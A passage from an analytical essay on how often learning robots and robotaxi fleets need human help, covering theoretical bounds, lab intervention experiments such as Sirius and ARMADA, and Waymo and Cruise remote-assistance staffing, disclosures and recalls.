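Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in situation x, π(x) is the mentor's action there, and π(x′) is the mentor's action in another situation x′. Using π(x′) in situation x can add at most L times the distance between the two situations to the risk. The learner mostly follows policies that fit the mentor's earlier answers. It asks the mentor when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is considering, and occasionally at random. Plaut and colleagues prove that the extra risk and the rate of asking then both go to zero.

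Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to learners that also have to do their job well, in a world where an early error can limit what is possible later. If it takes D numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions in T steps grows at most as

T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)),

so the rate of asking falls at least as fast as T^(−1/(2D+2)). With D = 1, a hundredfold increase in experience cuts this bound by a factor of about 3.2. With D = 10, it cuts the bound by only 19%, and halving it would take about 4 million times as much experience. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "only barely sublinear" when D is large.

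The bound covers the worst case, so a real robot could become independent much faster. But the proof requires the learner to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution situations. The learner also starts with no data, so it has to ask for help across the whole space of situations. According to the paper, starting from existing data, as most robots do, could improve the bounds significantly.

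## Experiments that track human intervention over rounds of learning

Several research groups have retrained a robot in rounds and measured how much human help it needed along the way. The need for help generally fell, as the theory predicts. But each group measured help differently, and most of the curves have only three or four points, so they are better evidence that the need fell than of how fast it fell.

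### One operator watching every run

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, a system called Sirius. A robot arm learned two tasks in simulation, fitting a square nut over a column and hanging a wrench on a hook. It learned two more on a real table, putting two gears onto their shafts and packing a coffee pod into a drawer. The first policy for each task learned from 30 to 80 demonstrations. One operator per task then watched every run and took over whenever the robot made a mistake or seemed about to. With this help, every run succeeded.

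The experiment had three rounds. While the robot worked with one policy, the team trained the next on all the data collected so far. A round ended when the operator's corrections totaled a third as many steps as the original demonstrations.

Sirius gives some of this data more weight than the rest. The software treats the 15 steps before each takeover as a separate class, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot had probably already gone wrong by then. These steps get no weight. Interventions get half of the total weight, demonstrations keep their natural share, and the robot's other steps get what remains. Each step in class c has the weight

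w(c) = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the class's share of the data and P*(c) is its intended share of the training. With invented shares, the weights work out as follows:

| Class | Share of data | Share of training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Interventions | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Steps just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |

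Here one step of human correction counts as much as 20 ordinary robot steps. On the simulated tasks, the policy did best when interventions had half the weight, and worse when they had more or less.

Liu and colleagues measured human workload as the percentage of steps in each round that the operator controlled. It fell from the first round to the last on all four tasks, and fell more than it did with an older weighting method. The percentages appear only in a chart. On the nut task, takeovers became rarer and shorter. This is some evidence against the idea that the cases that still need a human are harder, though it comes from only one simulated task.

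The team also tried storing only 500 runs, discarding those with the least intervention first. On the nut task, this worked at least as well as keeping all 3,000-plus runs. Runs without intervention therefore seem to add little to training, so a robot may learn less from each run as interventions become rarer.

The operator still had to watch every run, so a falling intervention share didn't free up any of their time. The share also depends on the operator, because someone who comes to trust the robot may wait longer before stepping in, which lowers the share even if the policy hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect one person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk.

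*Q-OIL* (2026), a later experiment with eight operators, suggests that human corrections are also quite noisy. Each operator supervised a robot on three simulated tasks while it learned, and tended to step in when the robot stalled. By the study's estimate of action quality, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Some of the other takeovers may still have been useful, for instance if the operator backed the arm away before trying again. But an intervention share counts every takeover equally.

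### Letting the software ask

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system designed to remove the need for people to watch robots constantly. It used one policy for 12 simulated household tasks and another for 10 tasks on real robot arms. Each policy started from 50 demonstrations per task and went through three rounds of 100 runs per task, with five human operators in all. In the first round, people watched everything because there was no trained monitor yet. In the next two, the monitor alerted a person when it predicted trouble, and that person decided whether to take over.

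This monitor, like the one Liu and colleagues built in 2023, simulates possible futures and checks them for signs of failure and for unfamiliar situations.

What is new is that both checks adapt as the policy improves. After each round, the team retrains the failure check on the latest takeovers, so it reflects what people currently consider risky. The unfamiliarity check raises an alarm when the predicted scene's distance from familiar ones exceeds a percentile θ of the distances in familiar data, where

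θ = 95.2 − 17.7 · e^(−3.2s)

and s is the share of the work the robot does without intervention. (The paper's formula has the human's share in place of s, which would make the monitor stricter as the robot improved. The stated aim and the axis of the accompanying graph both fit s.)

If the robot does half the work on a task alone, the threshold is at about the 92nd percentile, and roughly 8.4% of familiar scenes exceed it. If the robot does 90% of the work alone, only about 5.8% do. Some alarms therefore disappear because the threshold has moved. This also risks a feedback loop, in which fewer interventions loosen the threshold, and the looser threshold triggers fewer alarms and so fewer interventions.

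The results suggest that loosening the monitor didn't do much harm. Liu and colleagues report that the policies' success without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on real robots, while success with human help stayed above 95% in both. If the looser monitor had missed many failures, success with help should have dropped.

They also report that the return on human effort, here defined as the success rate divided by one plus the amount of human effort, rose over the rounds. Success with help was already above 95%, so any large rise must have come mainly from people doing less. But reducing human effort raises this measure only slightly. If effort is the share of steps under human control and success is 95%, halving the effort from 20% to 10% raises the return from 0.79 to 0.86.

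The method for deciding when a human should step in changed each round. In the first round a person watched constantly, in the second a monitor decided when to call someone, and in the third the monitor used different thresholds. The fall in human effort therefore reflects both a better policy and these changes in method.

### Rewinding before the correction

ARMADA, the system for which Yu and colleagues designed the FLOAT failure detector, also lets robots send requests for help. When FLOAT raises an alarm, a request joins a queue, and the next idle operator takes the oldest request. The operator then responds differently than in Sirius, because some failures leave nothing useful to correct. For example, if the robot tips over a cup of marbles, nobody can finish pouring them into the bowl.

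ARMADA therefore first has the robot retrace its movements to the latest moment at which its FLOAT score was no more than a fifth of the current score. If the alarm came at a score of 0.50, the robot returns to the last moment at 0.10 or below. The operator restores the scene and then shows the robot what to do from there. The correction starts from a situation the policy already reaches by itself, but restoring the scene takes extra human work.

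The team ran three rounds on their four real tasks (marbles, mug, mango and towel), retraining the policy twice. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 points with Sirius. They describe this as a more than twofold reduction, meaning that the fall was more than twice as large as with Sirius, not that the rate halved. Their claimed "fourfold" increase in success likewise means that ARMADA's gain of about 26 points was more than four times that of Sirius.

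ARMADA also needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round, because of the rewinding. The paper plots the starting and final rates without stating them in the text, and they matter a great deal for the comparison. With invented starting rates of 50% and 20%, the reported falls would give:

| | First round | Last round | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMADA | 50% | 26.7% | 23.3 | 47% |
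| Sirius | 20% | 11.2% | 8.8 | 44% |

In this case, ARMADA and Sirius would have reduced human intervention by almost the same proportion, but ARMADA would still need more than twice as much as Sirius. ARMADA ended with less intervention than Sirius only if it started less than 14.5 points above Sirius.

The two rates also measure different things. With Sirius, a person who is always watching decides when to step in, whereas ARMADA's detector triggers the calls for help, so false alarms add to the rate and missed failures don't. The settings listed for FLOAT initially place its threshold at the 90th percentile of scores from successful runs, so even a policy that never failed would call an operator in about one run out of ten. However, the team recalibrated the threshold in every round, which makes ARMADA's rounds easier to compare with one another than Sirius-Fleet's.

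### The choice of starting positions

Yu and colleagues also matched the robot's starting position and the layout of the scene across trials within each round. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the results don't show what happens when the robot moves somewhere new.

In a separate towel-folding test, three robots worked at once for three 20-minute periods, each in a scene with different distracting objects. After each period, the researchers retrained the shared policy and tested it in a fourth scene that was not in its training data. The success rate in that scene rose steadily and ended higher than when a single robot had collected data in one scene.

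The variety of scenes may not be the only reason, because three robots also provided three times as much running time and more than twice as much human correction as one. Yu and colleagues see the operator's busier schedule as an advantage because it produces more training data, but a company trying to reduce supervision would see it as a drawback. The researchers report how often the robot succeeded in the new scene, but not how often it would have asked for help there.

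Even within one scene, the choice of starting positions can greatly change a policy's failure rate. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that succeeded in 86% of runs, with 95% of its failures coming from a quarter of the starting positions. It must have failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. If half of its runs had started in the difficult quarter, the same policy would have failed 27% of the time instead of 14%.

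Mulligan uses this pattern to speed up learning. After each round, the operator returns to positions where the latest policy failed, then fills the rest of the next round with positions far from any already tried. If the robot makes a serious mistake, such as dropping an object, the operator corrects it and then demonstrates the whole task from the same start, because the correction alone might teach the policy only how to pick up what it has dropped.

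The real-world tasks were putting a marker in a holder, placing a nut on a peg and pressing a rope into two clips. An operator watched every training run, and together the robot and operator completed 98% of 1,009 runs. The share of time under human control generally fell from round to round, even though Mulligan kept returning to difficult positions, so the policy probably improved more than the fall suggests.

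For comparison, the team also trained policies on evenly spread starting positions. By the last round, the Mulligan policies, which also used a value function to choose among possible actions, succeeded without help 10 to 34 percentage points more often than these policies, but the share of human control was similar. Two policies of different quality can have similar intervention curves if the better one gets harder practice.

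That share also leaves out the complete demonstrations, which take operator time too. Ankile and colleagues warn against comparing their success rates across rounds, since each round used new test positions and conditions may have changed from day to day.

### Changes in the operator

Most of these teams retrained between rounds, but Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, updated the policy while the robot was working and released a new version after every five successful runs. Their most detailed record comes from a two-armed robot inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder. Over 41 runs, the robot was in motion for 21.6 minutes, and a person controlled it for about 48 seconds, or 3.7% of that time. The five-run moving average of the person's share fell after the early part of the session.

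This curve has far more points than the others, but they come from only about eight versions of the policy. It also includes only successful runs, so the time an operator spent on a run before giving up isn't counted.

Gu and colleagues say that their record can't separate learning from other changes over time. The operator may have become better with the controls, or more willing to let the robot try. The team also had people supervise a policy that didn't change, which could help separate these explanations. If interventions fell in that comparison too, changes in the operator must account for part of the decline. But the published curve covers only the session in which the policy was learning.

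After the team trained the unchanged policy on the data from its session, final success on this task was the same in both cases. The advantage of updating during work was that the robot could use the improvements sooner.

### Power law or exponential?

Under the assumptions set out earlier, handoffs should decline exponentially if all types of exception are about equally common, and as a power law if some are much rarer than others. These experiments have too few points to distinguish between the two:

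| Experiment | Points on the intervention curve | Who or what started an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Sirius | 3 | Operator |
| Sirius-Fleet | 3 | Operator, then a monitor with changing thresholds |
| ARMADA | 3 | Monitor, recalibrated each round |
| Mulligan | At least 4 on the nut task | Operator |
| *Training in Deployment* | 41 runs, about 8 policy versions | Operator |

The unit of experience can also change the apparent shape of the curve. Sirius ended each round after a fixed amount of human correction, so its rounds got longer as the robot improved. Suppose that each round ends after 1,000 steps of correction, and that the human's share is 20%, then 10%, then 5%. The rounds last 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps. Plotted by round, the share halves each time, which is an exponential decline. But if n is the number of steps the robot has completed before each round, the same three shares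 fit

20% / (1 + n/5,000)

exactly, and this curve approaches a power law as n grows.

Six data points are also too few to identify the shape of a curve, as the failure rates in *PreferenceFlow* (2026) show. The paper describes a method that leaves the policy unchanged and uses human interventions to train a second model that guides the policy's actions. The study measured success on four tasks with 0 to 50 intervention episodes per task, but didn't track how often the robot needed help. One of the two formulas below approaches a power law, and the other is an exponential decline toward a floor of 7.5%.

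| Intervention episodes, n | Measured failures | 31% / (1 + n/22) | 7.5% + 23.5% · 0.615^(n/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| 10 | 21.5% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| 20 | 16.5% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| 30 | 13.0% | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| 40 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 200 | Not tested | 3.1% | 7.5% |

The first ten episodes cut failures by 31% and the last ten by only 14%, which is evidence against a simple exponential decline to zero. But both formulas in the table fit the data well, even though they predict very different failure rates at 500 episodes, 1.3% for the first and 7.5% for the second.

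Within the range already tested, the two formulas differ most at ten episodes, and even there it would take nearly 20,000 test runs to distinguish them with reasonable confidence. Collecting 200 intervention episodes per task and then making 300 test runs would probably be enough, since one formula predicts about 9 failures and the other about 22.

In the human-takeover experiments in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the software marked every step of each successful run as human- or robot-controlled. A team could use such records to calculate the share of steps controlled by a human after each update, and a larger fleet could provide a longer record.

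Still, a longer laboratory experiment might not show how often rare exceptions occur outside the laboratory. In most of these studies, the objects stayed the same and only their positions varied. The Sirius gears, for instance, started somewhere within a 12-centimeter square. A robot that practices with the same two gears will never encounter anything as unusual as a parcel with a balloon tied to it. Its handoffs could decline exponentially in the laboratory but follow a power law in a busy warehouse. None of these experiments followed robots through months of ordinary work, in which new products arrive and operators change.

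## Handoff evidence from commercial fleets

Commercial fleets have the long records that the laboratory experiments lack. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week in ordinary traffic, and the company logs every exchange between a car and a remote agent. But very little of this data is public, so outsiders have to rely on staffing figures, recall filings and the companies' own statements about their progress, none of which gives a handoff rate.

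### Seven companies, no rates

In February 2026, Senator Markey wrote to seven vehicle companies to ask how often their cars receive remote help, for example per mile or per trip, and how often the human's input changes what the car was going to do. The answer to the second question would have helped to separate real exceptions from false alarms. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven had declined to say how often their cars receive help. At the end of that month, Markey (2026) urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to investigate the companies' remote operations.

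The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing a rate. Interiano, writing for Aurora, said only that the frequency "varies". Tesla didn't answer the question in its letter and cited trade secrets for whatever it left out, while Nuro cited security and privacy as well as trade secrets. May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly for past figures to be useful, and that the numbers could mislead because companies count sessions differently. This is a fair objection to ranking companies, as California's disengagement reports showed, but a weaker reason for a company not to publish its own rate each year with a definition attached.

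Waymo said in a letter that the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress. It also said that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance" of its driving system. These positions are hard to reconcile unless Waymo means that only the more detailed figures are informative.

### Waymo's claim of a decline

Waymo says in its letter that software improvements have "materially reduced the rate of RA [remote assistance] requests per mile over time" and that it expects this to continue. It also says that the cars themselves resolve "a vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers.

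Both claims are plausible. The first is what one would expect of a fleet that learns, and Waymo is in a position to know, because it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. But the letter gives no rate, no starting date and no size for the reduction, so "materially" could mean 20% or 95%. To check the claim, an outsider would need at least:

- the rate at two or more dates, with the same definition of a request
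- the kinds of roads the cars drove on at each date
- any changes to the rule for asking
- the share of requests that an agent answered

Waymo added freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This matters because if cars request help at a steady hourly rate, they make fewer requests per mile at higher speeds. For example, if a car averages 15 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the freeway, spending a tenth of its hours on freeways cuts its requests per mile by 23% compared with driving only in the city, even if its driving hasn't improved.

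The second claim makes the first harder to interpret. Suppose that 90 of every 100 requests resolve themselves within a few seconds. If Waymo reprogrammed its cars to wait a little longer before asking, most of those 90 would disappear from the count, but agents would still have about as many requests to answer. A decline in answered requests would be much better evidence of learning than a decline in the total.

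An outside firm could check such numbers without publishing them. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance program and spent several days at one of its centers. Waymo says the auditors examined training and safety practices, and whether the agents' work counted as assistance or as remote driving. Its description of the audit doesn't mention request rates.

Static obstacles fell from about 90% to about 6% of Motional's remote interactions, as mentioned earlier, but these shares don't show how much less help the cars need. Suppose the cars made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. If the other 10 stayed constant, a 6% share would mean about 0.6 requests about obstacles and 10.6 in total, a drop of 89% in all requests. But the share would also be 6% if the cars still made 100 requests, with 6 about obstacles and 94 about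 other things. The figures do support Motional's claim that its cars got better at avoiding obstacles, or at least that obstacles stopped being their main problem.

### What 70 agents can do

Waymo's staffing figures are more useful. Waymo disclosed that on February 17, 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides each week. *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, presented the disclosure as an important clue to a number Waymo had kept confidential.

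There are 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. If each agent helps one car at a time, at most 70 of the 3,000 vehicles (2.3%) can be getting help at any moment. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 agent-hours a week, so the fleet drives about 340 miles and provides 34 rides per agent-hour. A car can therefore get at most about 11 seconds of an agent's time per mile on average, or 106 seconds per ride.

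The 2.3% is based on the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked. Waymo doesn't say how many cars are on the road at once, but mileage gives a rough estimate. If cars in service average 15 miles per hour, the fleet's 4 million weekly miles take about 267,000 hours, so about 1,600 cars are driving at a typical moment. That makes about 23 moving cars per agent, and a ceiling of about 4.4% of driving time.

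All of these numbers limit how much human time the cars can receive, but say much less about how often they ask. The rate depends on how busy the agents are and how long each answer takes, as three invented cases show:

| Share of agents' time spent answering | Average time per answer | Miles per answered request | Miles per request, if agents answer only 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 seconds | 1.2 | 0.12 |
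| 40% | 30 seconds | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 60 seconds | 57 | 5.7 |

All three are consistent with 70 agents, even though the rates differ by a factor of nearly 50. The last column assumes that requests the car resolves itself take none of an agent's time. The total also includes the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and towing, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 70 were free to answer ordinary requests. It excludes other people who help the cars, such as those who retrieve stranded ones.

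A second staffing figure would be more useful than the first. By November 2026 Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. At 43 vehicles per agent, that fleet would need about 105 agents on duty. If Waymo still had 70 on duty, each would cover 64 vehicles, and the maximum human time available per vehicle would have fallen by a third. Even that wouldn't prove that requests had become rarer, because Waymo might have had too many agents in February or might have let waiting times grow since.

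### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, revealed more about its remote help than Waymo has, though under pressure. In November 2023, shortly after Cruise had stopped its driverless service, the New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that the figure measured how often cars opened a session with a remote assistant, and that many sessions ended before the assistant had looked at the scene. He said remote assistance was in use for 2% to 4% of driverless time. Cruise also told CNBC that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

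The frequency of sessions and the share of time they took give an estimate of their length. At 10 miles per hour, a car takes 15 to 30 minutes to cover 2.5 to 5 miles, and 3% of that is 27 to 54 seconds. One assistant per 15 to 20 cars could help each car for 5% to 6.7% of the time, so if the cars received help 2% to 4% of the time, the assistants were busy for about 30% to 80% of the time.

Cruise's 15 to 20 cars per assistant and Waymo's 43 are probably not comparable, so they don't show that robotaxis needed less than half as much help by 2026. Cruise's ratio seems to cover only cars in driverless service, while Waymo's includes every car it owns. On the rough estimate above, Waymo had 23 moving cars per agent, which is close to Cruise's figure. If Waymo's agents were as busy as Cruise's, its cars received help for 1.3% to 3.5% of their driving time, which overlaps with Cruise's 2% to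 4%.

So these figures don't show much improvement in human time per hour of driving, although they don't rule it out. An average speed of 10 miles per hour instead of 15 would raise Waymo's ratio to 34 moving cars per agent. The two companies also drove in different cities and may have set very different rules for when cars request help. Waymo has its cars request help in some situations they could handle alone.

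### More cars in more places

Waymo's growth since February should raise its average handoff rate, at least for a time. Its letter to Markey described service in six US cities. By the summer it had nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. The number of places it served grew faster than its fleet, so more of the driving was probably on streets where Waymo had little experience.

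The expansion has also produced some public failures. On the Fourth of July, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks. Waymo's cars blocked intersections as the crowd tried to get home, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to a New York Times report cited by Entrepreneur. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire.

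The account doesn't include how many of the cars had requested help or how long they waited. As in the power failure of the previous December, many cars had trouble in the same place at the same time. But everyone knew the date of the fireworks in advance, so Waymo could have kept its cars away from the waterfront without improving how they handle crowds.

The industry calls such moments edge cases, according to Entrepreneur. But in a July letter to developers of automated vehicles, Jonathan Morrison, who heads the federal regulator NHTSA, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Morrison also cited failures to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones, and gave companies until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem, according to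 Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

His objection matters for the argument that handoffs decline with experience. If exceptions recur and each correction works, a fleet should learn to handle the common types first, leaving only rare ones. Trouble at emergency scenes after more than 100 million driverless miles therefore needs another explanation. The cars may not detect that they are in difficulty, so nobody corrects them until something goes wrong. Or the scenes may differ so much that a correction from one doesn't help at the next.

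However, the letter doesn't give the number of emergency scenes the cars handled well. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, encounters an emergency scene every 5,000 miles, and handles 99% of them correctly. It would encounter 800 a week and get 8 wrong. That would be more than enough for a regulator to see a pattern, and each error could delay an ambulance, even though the cars had learned most of what they needed to know about emergency scenes.

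### Totals and rates

The same distinction applies to every report that Waymo's failures are becoming more common. If a fleet drives five times as many miles as before and has three times as many incidents, the rate per mile has fallen by 40%. The total matters to a fire chief who has to deal with stranded cars, but judging whether the fleet is learning requires the rate. For most kinds of incident, only the total, or part of it, is public.

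Crashes are an exception because companies have to report them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers the 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. The cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, which would be fewer than 0.8 such crashes per million miles. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

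A low crash rate is compatible with any handoff rate, since a car that constantly stopped to ask for help might rarely crash. But the review is still relevant to handoffs because it found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, and usually stopped in the wrong place.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US 101, though the company had not cleared that car for freeway driving. It stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. After about two minutes, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. In March 2026, according to a rider in Miami, another car reached the edge of its permitted area because of construction and stopped across a freeway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until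 someone towed it.

Both cars had apparently detected that they couldn't continue, as a handoff requires. The article doesn't mention whether a remote agent tried to help. Either way, cars that detect every situation they can't handle can still cause accidents if they wait for help in dangerous places.

### Did the recalled cars ask for help?

Waymo's 2026 recalls are the best public record of what its cars do in situations they can't handle. In each case, the car may have asked for help and got poor advice, asked and carried on, or never asked. Only the last would clearly be a missed exception as defined here.

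Waymo's May recall over flooded roads followed an incident in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, a car might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. The defect was in how the car responded after detecting the hazard, so a better detector of unfamiliar situations wouldn't have fixed it.

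The June recall covered 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, lists 13 cases of this. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps, and seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between the cones. Waymo says some cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, while others may have recognized it but put more weight on avoiding another hazard.

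The filing doesn't record whether any of the 13 cars contacted an agent. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo that entered a construction zone in May, told CBS News that the car sped up among the signs and lights while police chased it. The car probably wasn't waiting for advice, then, but it could have sent a request while driving, as Waymo's cars often do.

Waymo's remedy includes software that recognizes the zones better and slows down in them, along with changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters one. If agents now get involved where they previously didn't, the fix will increase the number of handoffs while making the cars safer, and anyone who looks only at the number of requests would think the cars had gotten worse.

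In November Waymo filed two more recalls, the first for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving in them. The notice describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. Neither article mentions requests for help.

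The second recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies's summary of the filing, a car stopped for an officer's signal on May 8. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report of a crash in Austin that is probably the same one. The car was traveling at 8 miles per hour and slowed to yield before the impact. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed a tow.

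That report doesn't mention a remote agent either. This is weak evidence that the car never requested remote help, because Waymo may leave remote assistance out of its crash reports unless it thinks the agent contributed to the crash. Zoox told Markey's office that it would state in its own reports whether remote staff played a role.

| Recall | Did the car recognize the problem? | Did it ask for help? |
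|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes, May | Yes, but it might not stop | The defect description doesn't say |
| Freeway construction zones, June | Not always | The filing doesn't say |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | Apparently not properly | Press accounts don't say |
| Officers directing traffic, November | Yes, until it lost sight of the officer | The probable crash report mentions no request |

Many of these cars probably drove on without requesting help because they either misread the scene or assigned high confidence to the wrong plan. If so, Waymo's requests per mile could have fallen while these failures continued. This is an inference from the cars' behavior, and Waymo's request logs would show whether it is correct.

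### Corrections that did not last

The freeway recalls also give some idea of how well corrections work outside the laboratory. After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. Seven cars then drove into construction on May 18. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and installed new software on all its driverless cars by June 29. Eight more incidents with closed lanes occurred between October 1 and November 6. Waymo released an update on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes, but three cars entered closed lanes on November 9. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

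After the June recall, Koopman had already questioned how Waymo validates its rapid fixes, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. Waymo's update for stopped school buses raises similar doubts. NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it, according to The Straits Times.

The chance that a correction works, g, seems to have been low for closed lanes, but the incidents don't show that it was zero. The filings and articles list 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The count fell only slightly, but Waymo restricted its freeway driving for part of the first period and operated a larger fleet in the second. If its cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the second period, the rate per mile fell by 58%.

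The incidents were also not independent. All 13 spring entries came from three dates, and if seven cars follow one another past the same cones, that is closer to one failure than to seven. With so few separate events, it would be hard to tell whether the June software helped even if the true mileage were known.

The freeway halt will also affect Waymo's handoff rate. In the earlier example, a car that returns to city-only driving makes 30% more requests per mile, so anyone comparing Waymo's rates before and after November 2026 will have to allow for the halt.

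### Warehouse, sidewalk and home robots

A warehouse arm is easier to assess than a car because it makes many similar attempts per hour and its software can usually detect whether a pick succeeded. Plus One Robotics claims that people answer its robots' requests in six seconds, and its chief executive expects retraining to make requests rarer, but neither can substitute for a measured request rate.

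As with Waymo, a staffing ratio would put an upper limit on the handoff rate. A crew chief who did nothing else could give 600 six-second answers an hour. If one crew chief covers 50 arms that each make 600 picks an hour, or 30,000 in total, the arms can't be getting help with more than 2% of their picks. If the company later assigned 100 arms to each crew chief, the limit would be 1%.

This ceiling is more informative than Waymo's because each answer takes about the same time and nearly every arm in use is picking. Estimating the true rate would still require knowing how busy the crew chiefs are. If they spent only a tenth of their time answering at first, the true rate was 0.2%, and the number of arms could double without any improvement.

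Sidewalk delivery companies may prefer to report the share of time their robots operate autonomously, but that percentage doesn't show how many handoffs the robots make. If a robot is autonomous for 99% of its time on 30-minute deliveries, it could need one 18-second rescue on every trip or one three-minute rescue on every tenth trip. The percentage also depends on whether the company counts the time a robot spends standing still, waiting for someone to answer.

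Home robots can require much longer help. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it said owners could schedule sessions in which a 1X employee would remotely guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. The company presented these sessions as a way for NEO to learn. A half-hour session takes as much human time as 300 of the crew chief's six-second answers.

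It also starts differently from most handoffs described so far, because the owner decides in advance that the robot needs help and no runtime monitor has to detect an exception. The number of sessions therefore depends heavily on what owners ask for. If a robot learns to fold shirts and its owner then asks it to iron them, the owner may book as many sessions as before.
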